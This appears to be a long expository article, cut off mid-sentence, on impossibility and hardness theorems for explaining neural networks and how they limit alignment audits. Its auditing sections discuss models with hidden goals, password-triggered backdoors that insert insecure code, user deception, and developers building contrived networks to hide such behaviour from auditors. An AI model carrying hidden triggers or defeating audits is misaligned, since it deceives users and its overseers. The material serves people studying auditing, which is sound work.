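# Impossibility and hardness results for explaining neural networks, and what they mean for auditing

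## Explanations, audits and how to read an impossibility theorem

Explainability, or interpretability, is the study of why a trained neural network gives the outputs it gives. Most researchers in the field build tools that produce explanations. Since about 2020, a smaller group of computer scientists has studied the limits of these tools, and many of their results are negative. Some explanations take too long to compute, some cannot have all the properties users want, and some are only one of several that fit the evidence equally well. These results matter for AI safety because auditors use explanations to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. To judge how far a theorem limits an auditor, a reader needs some vocabulary from machine learning and from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how long they take to solve.

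### Neural networks and four ways to explain them

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. In many of the theorems the rule is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, an early paper in this line of work, write the computation of layer $i$ as

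$$h^{(i)} = f(h^{(i-1)}W^{(i)} + b^{(i)})$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input, $W^{(i)}$ holds the layer's weights, $b^{(i)}$ its biases, and $f$ is the rule. Their networks answer yes or no: the last layer returns 1 if its sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A language model is a function of the same general kind with more elaborate layers. It takes in text as numbers and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text.

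A neuron can act as a logic gate. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, a ReLU neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is a logical AND. With one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is a logical NOT. A researcher can combine these gates to build any logical circuit inside a network. Many hardness proofs use this fact to encode a problem already known to be hard in a network, so that anyone who could explain the network quickly could also solve the problem quickly.

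Anyone who has a network's weights can inspect every part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can compute the output for any input and change any internal value with perfect precision, yet still not understand the system as a whole. An explanation is meant to provide that understanding in a form short enough for a person to use. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers, and an author who demands to know why the system rejected their paper. The author could get four kinds of answer.

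A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. For example, the author might learn that the paper's length counted three points against it, the small font two points against it, and the reference list one point in its favour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the best-known methods for computing these scores.

Alternatively, the editor could name a set of features that guarantees the decision. In the example of Barceló and colleagues, the system rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else the paper contains. Researchers call such a set a sufficient reason. Suppose some features of an input keep their values and the others are left blank. Each way of filling in the blanks is a completion, and the fixed features are a sufficient reason if every completion gets the same output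 as the original input. For example, if three judges decide by majority and vote yes, yes and no, the first two votes are a sufficient reason for the verdict.

A circuit is a part of the network, some of its neurons or connections, that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Here the answer to the author would be that forty of the network's million neurons make it reject long papers. Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network, for instance by setting their activations (the numbers that neurons output) to zero, and seeing what changes. In activation patching, they overwrite activations with values recorded while the network processed a different input. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces what the full model does.

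The most ambitious answer matches the network to an algorithm. The editor would say that the network first checks the page count, then the font size, and rejects the paper if both fail. This claim covers the steps as well as the result. Two cashiers can use different steps to reach the same change, with one subtracting the price from the banknote and the other counting up from the price. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match. A common way to test for a shared procedure is to intervene on both the algorithm and the network. If changing a step of the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The function that translates activations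 into the algorithm's variables is called an alignment map, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

Any of these answers can be local, holding for given inputs, or global, holding for all possible inputs. For example, a circuit may reproduce the network's decision on one paper but not on another.

### What an auditor claims

In an alignment audit, an auditor examines a trained model for hidden goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend. The auditor can make three kinds of claim. A finding of presence is the claim that the model has a certain behaviour, such as inserting a security hole into code when a prompt mentions a particular company. A finding of absence is the claim that the model lacks the behaviour on all inputs of interest. A claim about cause attributes the behaviour to a particular mechanism inside the model.

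One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a particular behaviour. If an auditor has a prompt on which the model inserts the security hole, anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and check, even if the auditor found it through an unreliable explanation, a lucky guess or a tip from an employee. Showing that the behaviour is absent is harder, because the claim covers every input and each test covers only one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just twenty tokens. Random sampling can still show that misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use. An auditor who draws 3,000 prompts at random from real traffic and sees no misbehaviour can be 95% confident that the rate on such traffic is below about one in a thousand. But a behaviour that appears only after a secret password may have a rate of practically zero in real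 traffic, in which case a clean sample is no evidence against it.

Outputs alone cannot establish what caused a model's misbehaviour, because different mechanisms can produce the same misbehaviour. An auditor has to intervene inside the model and then rule out other mechanisms that would respond to the intervention in the same way. A claim that a model has a hidden goal is partly a claim about cause. A single transcript can show that the model deceived a user, but attributing that deception to a lasting goal requires an inference about what produced it.

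### Easy problems and hard ones

Complexity theorists measure how the running time of an algorithm grows with the size $n$ of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Finding the largest number in a list of $n$ numbers takes about $n$ steps, and running a network on one input takes steps roughly in proportion to its number of weights. Trying every setting of $n$ on/off switches takes $2^n$ steps. When $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, but $2^{100}$ steps would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

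NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to show the difference between finding a solution and checking one, because filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group known as a clique. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", for instance, is true when x and z are true and y is false.

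A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. SAT and clique are both NP-hard, and a polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

An auditor's finding of presence has the same structure as a problem in NP, since the bad input may be hard to find but is quick to check. A finding of absence, which claims that no bad input exists, has the structure of a problem in coNP. A single counterexample quickly refutes the claim, but if it is true, there is no obvious short proof.

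Some problems combine the two shapes. Suppose the rejected author wants the shortest sufficient reason. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most $k$ features such that, for every completion, the decision stays the same. Even to check one candidate set, the author must search all completions for a counterexample. Problems with a "there is" followed by a "for every" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^p$. Barceló and colleagues describe this class as the problems solvable in NP with an oracle that answers NP questions in one step, and most theorists believe its hardest problems are outside NP.

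Counting problems replace "is there one?" with "how many are there?", and their class is #P. In the vote of three judges, if the first vote is fixed as yes and the other two are left blank, three of the four completions produce a yes. If the other two judges voted by coin toss, the chance of a yes would be three in four, so counting completions amounts to computing a probability. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A computer can quickly find one way to assign $n$ workers to $n$ jobs they are qualified for, but counting all such assignments means computing a quantity called the permanent. Leslie Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

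NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with the total size of the input, but sometimes the difficulty depends mainly on one small part of it. For example, a museum curator might want to place at most $k$ guards at the junctions between corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This problem is NP-hard, but the curator can solve it by picking any unguarded corridor, trying a guard at each end, and repeating until $k$ guards are placed. This gives at most $2^k$ combinations, however large the museum, and each is quick to check. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast. Theorists expect no such algorithm for finding cliques of size $k$, because that problem is hard for a class called W[1], which they believe contains problems that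 are not fixed-parameter tractable.

The label "fixed-parameter tractable" (FPT) can make an algorithm sound more practical than it is. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives a method for finding at most $k$ variables in a formula that, once fixed, leave an easy formula with a tree-like structure. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the formula but doubly exponentially with $k$. If that factor were exactly $2^{2^k}$, it would be about four billion at $k = 5$ and about $10^{19}$ at $k = 6$. With a slightly broader definition of "easy formula", the problem is W[1]-hard.

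The last way around hardness is approximation, which means accepting an answer that is provably close to the best. The curator can put guards at both ends of an unguarded corridor and repeat until every corridor is guarded. This never takes more than twice the minimum number of guards, because even the best plan needs a separate guard for each corridor chosen. Some other problems are NP-hard to approximate even within a factor of two.

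### Hard in the worst case, often solved in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those instances may be rare or common in practice. An average-case result concerns typical instances drawn from a stated distribution, and it is much harder to prove. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a code is useless if it resists attack only for a few unusual keys.

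Satisfiability shows how wide the gap between worst-case hardness and practical difficulty can be. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes it as both the embodiment of worst-case hardness and an essential tool for solving many kinds of problems efficiently. The dominant method is conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, fills in all the values that the guess forces, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches a contradiction. From the contradiction it derives a new condition that rules out the guesses responsible, adds it to the formula, and backtracks. CDCL solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with thousands to millions of variables, but they can fail on random formulas of modest size.

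SAT solvers do not always succeed. In the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, the winner solved 327 of 400 formulas and the runner-up solved 321, according to the official results reproduced in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025). *SAT-ACT* (2026) pooled the 1,200 formulas from the 2023 to 2025 competitions and tested the solver CaDiCaL and a version of it guided by a neural network. Both failed on 411 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Competition organisers look for formulas that separate good solvers from better ones, so these failure rates are higher than an engineer would see in ordinary work.

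Researchers have only a partial account of why industrial formulas are easier. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) introduces a measure of a formula's structure that tracks how well solvers perform on industrial instances. Scrambling formulas made their structure worse by this measure and slowed the solver down. Hidden regularity seems to explain much of why these formulas are easier. Trained networks have regularities too, but solvers' success on hardware designs is no evidence that questions about trained networks are equally easy, which has to be tested with experiments on networks.

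Theory can also advance without changing practice. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per condition) needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm, and a second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best guarantee does anything cleverer than exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of OpenAI's algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL),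 the standard method in practical SAT solvers.

Explanation lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis now rest on a false premise, although, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), their conclusions may still be true. The refutation does not disprove the premises of theorems that assume only P ≠ NP, or that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The second assumption would have followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis and has now lost that support.

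P ≠ NP remained unproved in early December 2026. Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics on 3 December. A day later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, discussed the recent proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but reported nothing on P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it a point when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Experts disagree about how soon a proof will come. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson wrote the day after that post that a proof now felt "not far", while Fortnow, who also believes the conjecture, does not expect to see one in his lifetime. A proof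 would remove the "unless P = NP" from the hardness theorems, but they would still describe only the worst case. Fortnow observes that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

### Three forms of negative result

Hardness theorems show that a task has no fast algorithm, usually assuming P ≠ NP. The explanation exists, and an algorithm could find it given enough time. Auditors can respond by using heuristics, restricting the kind of network, or accepting approximate answers.

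An impossibility theorem in the strict sense shows that no method can have certain properties together. For example, no flat map of the Earth can keep all areas and all angles correct. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would change this. A mapmaker has to give up one property or accept both in weakened form, depending on what the map is for. Several theorems about feature attributions have this form.

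In other cases the evidence fits several explanations. If an investigator knows only that two numbers add up to ten, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Identifiability means that only one explanation satisfies the criteria in use. Without it, two researchers can find different explanations that both pass every test. More computing power only turns up more candidates. Choosing between them requires a new kind of measurement or a stricter criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its internal computations, but this leaves open whether the tests in use can identify it.

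Redundancy in a network can make a circuit easier to find but harder to single out as the right explanation. When a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour, a heuristic search is more likely to find one of them, but the auditor has less reason to think that it is the one that matters.

### Questions to put to each theorem

An impossibility theorem may concern one fixed model or all models in a class. Hardness results are of the second kind, because complexity classes apply only to families of problems that grow without limit. For one fixed network and one yes-or-no question about it, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer instantly, even if nobody knows which. An NP-hardness theorem therefore rules out a general tool that always succeeds quickly, but it does not show that the particular model an auditor is examining is a hard case.

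Theorems also differ in whether they cover only exact answers or approximate ones too. Proofs about finding the single smallest circuit, or about computing exact scores, may no longer apply once a small error is allowed. A result matters much more to an auditor if the approximate version is also hard. The kind of error allowed matters too. An explanation that holds on 99.9% of inputs may be good enough for a developer fixing common errors but miss the one input a safety auditor is looking for.

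Ordinary training might seldom produce the contrived networks that appear in hardness proofs, and an honest developer has no reason to build one. But a developer with something to hide can follow the proof to build one on purpose. That makes the worst case realistic, so auditors need to check any explanations such a developer supplies.

Finally, a theorem matters to an auditor only if it concerns a question the auditor wants answered. The theorems of Barceló and colleagues deal with yes-or-no inputs, and their counting problem treats the unknown features as independent coin tosses, whereas the words in a real prompt depend on one another. Many hardness results concern the smallest explanation of some kind, but an auditor who has found forty neurons that make a model leak passwords can usually act on the finding without knowing whether fewer would be enough.

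## Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

People who read a feature attribution usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed. For example, an author told that length lowered a paper's score by three points may cut pages and expect a better verdict. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reasoning can fail. Their theorem covers a broad group of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and applies to model classes about as rich as neural networks. Someone who sees only the attribution scores may predict the model's behavior near an input no better than by guessing at random. This is an impossibility theorem in the strict sense, because it holds even with exact attributions and unlimited computing power.

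### How the two methods divide up an output

Both methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline, which may be a single reference input $b$, such as a black image, or a random input $X$ from ordinary data.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features join the team one at a time in random order. Those that have joined take their values from $x$, and the rest take theirs from the baseline. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output at the moment it joins:

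$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \subseteq [d]\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $v(J)$ is the model's average output when the features in $J$ have joined.

Integrated Gradients goes from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the model's slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt$$

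Suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). SHAP changes the features from 0 to 1 one at a time and averages each feature's effect over both orders. The first change leaves the output at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each feature changes second in one of the two orders, so SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores.

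The theorem depends on two properties that both methods have. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$\phi_j(af + cg,\,x) = a\,\phi_j(f,x) + c\,\phi_j(g,x)$$

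When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This score depends on the values of $f_j$ at the input and at the baseline, but not on how $f_j$ behaves near the input.

### An attribution with the wrong sign

For example, the one-feature model $f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x$ outputs −0.25 at the input $x = 1$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of −0.25. But the slope, $1.5x - 1$, is +0.5 at $x = 1$, and raising the feature to 1.2 raises the output to −0.12. A user would naturally conclude from the negative score that raising the feature would lower the output.

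The score is negative because the function falls from 0 to about −0.33 as $x$ goes from 0 to two thirds, and only then starts to rise. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the path, and the long descent outweighs the short climb. The straight line $g(x) = -0.25x$ has the same outputs at the input and the baseline and the same score of −0.25, but its slope is negative everywhere. A user who sees only the score cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

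With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the score of $f$ becomes +0.0425, which has the right sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path, and recommends that researchers report those choices. Reporting the baseline does not remove the ambiguity, though, because $f$ and $g$ get the same score from the same baseline.

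### The scores as evidence in a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a theorem by treating the user as someone who carries out a hypothesis test. The user wants to know whether the model has some behaviour near $x$, such as an output that rises with feature $j$. The user sees the attribution and answers yes or no, and may use any rule, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it does not. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in the class for which the answer should be yes or no respectively. The theorem is the bound

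$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a biased coin reaches this bound. If the coin lands on yes 70% of the time, sensitivity is 0.7 and specificity is 0.3, which sum to 1. A useful test would have a sum well above 1, and a perfect one would have a sum of 2.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about. Second, the class of models contains simple piecewise linear functions, which join straight pieces end to end. ReLU networks can represent such functions easily.

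The proof changes the model far from the input, where the user's question does not apply but the baseline still affects the score. In the example above, suppose the user asks about inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding the term $s \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - x)$ to $f$ takes a single extra neuron. The term is zero for every input above 0.8, so the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood does not change. At the baseline it equals $0.8s$, so the score changes from −0.25 to $-0.25 - 0.8s$. With $s = -12.8125$ the score is +10, and other values of $s$ produce any other score. In a model with many features, one such neuron per feature is enough to set all the scores independently, because by linearity a change in one feature's function does not affect the other features' scores.

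To prove the bound, take one model that has the behaviour and one that lacks it, and alter both far from $x$ until they have identical attributions. The user sees the same scores in both cases, and so answers yes with the same probability $p$. Sensitivity is then at most $p$ and specificity at most $1-p$, so their sum is at most 1.

Plain gradients are not complete, so this argument does not apply to them. They measure the slope at $x$ itself, and changes to the model far from $x$ do not affect them. In the example, the gradient is +0.5 whatever the value of $s$.

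### How often the scores mislead

We can't tell from a worst-case bound how often attributions go wrong, because that depends on which models are likely. Suppose $f(x) = ax^2 + cx$, where $a$ and $c$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. With a baseline of 0, the attribution score at $x = 1$ is $a + c$ and the slope is $2a + c$. These have opposite signs only about 10% of the time, while a coin toss would get the sign wrong 50% of the time. If $x^{10}$ replaces $x^2$, the slope becomes $10a + c$, and the signs differ about 22% of the time.

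Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on trained networks, using two tasks: recourse, which means finding how to change a feature to get a better output, and identifying spurious features, which should not matter but may affect the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed about as well as guessing, so the problem is not limited to networks built for a proof. Plain gradients did better in some comparisons. This fits the mathematics, since a gradient measures the effect of very small changes to a feature, although it becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

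### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For example, a user who wants to know whether raising a feature raises the output can raise the feature and compare the outputs.

The cost grows exponentially with the number of features if the user wants to cover all combinations of changes. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling prompts from real traffic. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of the neighbourhood, a user who accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing it needs at most about

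$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

queries. If the behaviour is limited to half of each feature's range, then $p = 2^{-d}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, ten features require about 3,000 queries, twenty features about 3 million, and a hundred features about $4 \times 10^{30}$.

Users can avoid this growth by asking a narrower question. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, change one feature at a time. They study people whom a lender's model has turned down, and define the responsiveness of feature $j$ as the share of possible changes to it that would reverse the decision:

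$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = \text{approve} \mid x' \in R_j(x)\bigr)$$

where $R_j(x)$ contains every input that the applicant could reach by changing feature $j$. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or to zero would lead to approval, but reducing it to one would not, so this feature scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

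Cheon and colleagues compared responsiveness scores with SHAP for a person whom a model had denied credit. None of the four features with the largest SHAP scores gave the person a way to reverse the decision. Some, such as age, were impossible to change, and changing others, such as credit utilisation, would not have reversed it. The responsiveness scores identified the only two features that could, monthly income and multiple credit lines. SHAP failed here partly for a reason unrelated to the theorem, which is that it doesn't account for which features a person can change. Responsiveness scores can't distinguish a fixed decision from one that changes only when the applicant alters two or more features together, because every feature scores zero in both cases.

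### Simpler models and more explanations

An obvious response to the theorem is that real models may be simpler than its assumptions allow. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examined how simple a model has to be. They start with a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$. Once the user sees the prediction at $x_0$, the remaining candidates are the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ that make the same prediction, which form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. An explanation narrows these down to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a large enough random sample $S$ of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that was possible before:

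$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

SHAP fails even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests on single features, and its depth is the largest number of tests applied to any input. The SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample while keeping those quantities fixed. If the user knows a limit on the depth, SHAP becomes informative, because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, which restricts the predictions it can produce while keeping those quantities fixed.

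The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to plain gradients, but these also fail to predict the model's behavior at other inputs. Adding tiny wiggles to a straight line can give it any slope at $x_0$ while barely changing its outputs. To predict the effect of a larger change from a gradient, a user therefore needs outside knowledge of the model, namely a limit on how fast its slope can change.

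Günther and colleagues prove that in these rich classes, if a single SHAP or gradient explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. Their criterion counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, so a user who considers some models more likely than others could still learn something from the scores. They leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, along with text and language models, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code.

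One kind of explanation, the anchor, does better. It consists of a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and age below 40", and the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as $x_0$. When that share is 100%, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every input that satisfies the rule gets the same decision. At 99%, it is uninformative for such trees, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region the rule covers.

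SHAP can also support a guarantee about the model as a whole, if users compute it on the right inputs. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over their data and discard the feature if the average is near zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this practice is unsafe. It constructs a function on a ring-shaped set of data whose first feature has a SHAP score of exactly zero at every point on the ring, even though the function depends on that feature. SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the function's outputs there cancel the feature's effect.

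Bhattacharjee and colleagues compute the scores on mixed inputs too, meaning all combinations of values that the features take separately. A feature's SHAP scores are zero on all mixed inputs if and only if the function ignores the feature on all of them. In practice, users can shuffle each column of their data table independently before they run SHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average score on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect. This does not contradict the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the scores at a single input. But the average can also be small for a feature that matters only in rare cases, such as in combination with a secret password.

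### Tests on language models

Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because no sentence represents "no information" the way a black image might. A common choice is to replace each word's numerical representation with zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that this makes Integrated Gradients work poorly on language models, because the path from zeros to the real text passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data. In its example, the method overstates the influence of early words and obscures the decisive word, "Columbia". SHAP has a more basic problem when a model writes freely, because there is no single output to divide among the input words. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text generation.

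Integrated Gradients still did much better than chance in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which compared attribution methods on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test measures how much better the model performs with a method's top-ranked words available than with them masked. On the reading-comprehension questions in SQuAD, the difference was 61.6 points for Integrated Gradients and 1.8 for a random ranking. It was 11.1 against 1.5 on IMDb film reviews, and 14.6 against 8.6 on factual prompts. A simpler method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, was close to random on the last two datasets.

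These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. Masking a word moves the input far towards something like the baseline, and complete methods are designed to account for the difference between the input and the baseline. The theorem concerns smaller changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym. A method can therefore be good at finding the words that most affect a model's output and still fail to predict how the output would change if those words were slightly different.

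Masking tests can also mislead. One popular type keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. No method was then consistently best at identifying words sufficient to preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

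In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied attribution to features inside the small language model GPT-2. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise from these features whether a film review was positive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored the features by their contribution to a probe's output. To check the scores, the researchers changed 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

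The SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated weakly with how much a feature mattered, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, and hardly at all with whether it pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The weights of a linear probe, which are its plain gradients, did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41, but worse on size, with 0.10. The methods agreed with one another far more than with the measured effects, so an auditor should not treat agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients as confirmation.

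The failure on direction is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its mean activation on the test sentences and on the baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely sampling noise. Scores for individual sentences did slightly better. Some of the mismatch may also come from the probe, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2 itself.

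Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the attributions picked out the changed features. A random ranking would put a changed feature above an unchanged one half of the time. SHAP did so 79% of the time after they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 52% of the time after they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They warn against concluding that no feature has an effect just because switching off individual features shows none.

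### What an auditor loses

An auditor who can run the model can test how it behaves near an input without using attributions. For a prompt of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token. The auditor can feasibly test a small model on all of them, and a sample may be enough. Replacing two tokens at once gives about $5 \times 10^{11}$ possibilities, which is too many to try. The theorem shows that attribution scores alone cannot replace these tests, although they had looked like a way to avoid them.

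SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still help an auditor decide where to look. If Integrated Gradients gives a company's name a high score in a prompt that leads to insecure code, the auditor can replace the name and run the model again. Any finding that the name affects the code then rests on the new outputs, so a misleading score only wastes some tests. A low score is poor evidence that a word has no effect, because the model could still respond strongly to a small change in that word. Scores for input words are also not enough to support a claim about cause.

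The theorem matters more to people who receive attributions but cannot run the model, such as a rejected loan applicant or an outside reviewer with only the developer's report. They cannot query the model to see what a small change would do, and even exact scores from an honest developer may leave them guessing. If they do not trust the developer, they also have to verify that the scores are genuine, which is a separate problem that often takes substantial resources to solve.

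## Attributions that cannot be robust, stable and useful at once

Some attributions are designed to give loan applicants the advice that SHAP cannot reliably give. However, *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, any attribution that always gives usable advice must give very different advice to some almost identical people.

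### Why useful advice has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues read an attribution $\varphi(x)$ as a direction in which the user should move. The user can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants a benefit of at least $\tau$. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards an input within distance $\delta$ that gives this benefit, whenever such an input exists. In that case the attribution can have any length except zero, because the zero vector has no direction. If no such input exists, the attribution can be anything. Robustness means that $\varphi$ is continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the attribution only slightly.

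Each property is easy to achieve alone. A vector that points from the input to the nearest good enough input always provides recourse. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over small random changes to the input, is always continuous.

To see the conflict, take the model $f(x) = x^2$ and a user who wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. Moving left works for every $x$ up to 0.25, and moving right works for every $x$ from −0.25 upwards. A user at −0.5 must therefore go left, and a user at 0.5 must go right. The attribution is negative at the first point and positive at the second, so if it is continuous it equals zero somewhere in between. The zero has to fall between −0.25 and 0.25, since elsewhere only one sign is correct. But in that interval both directions work, so a user at the zero gets no advice when any advice would do. In general the interval is

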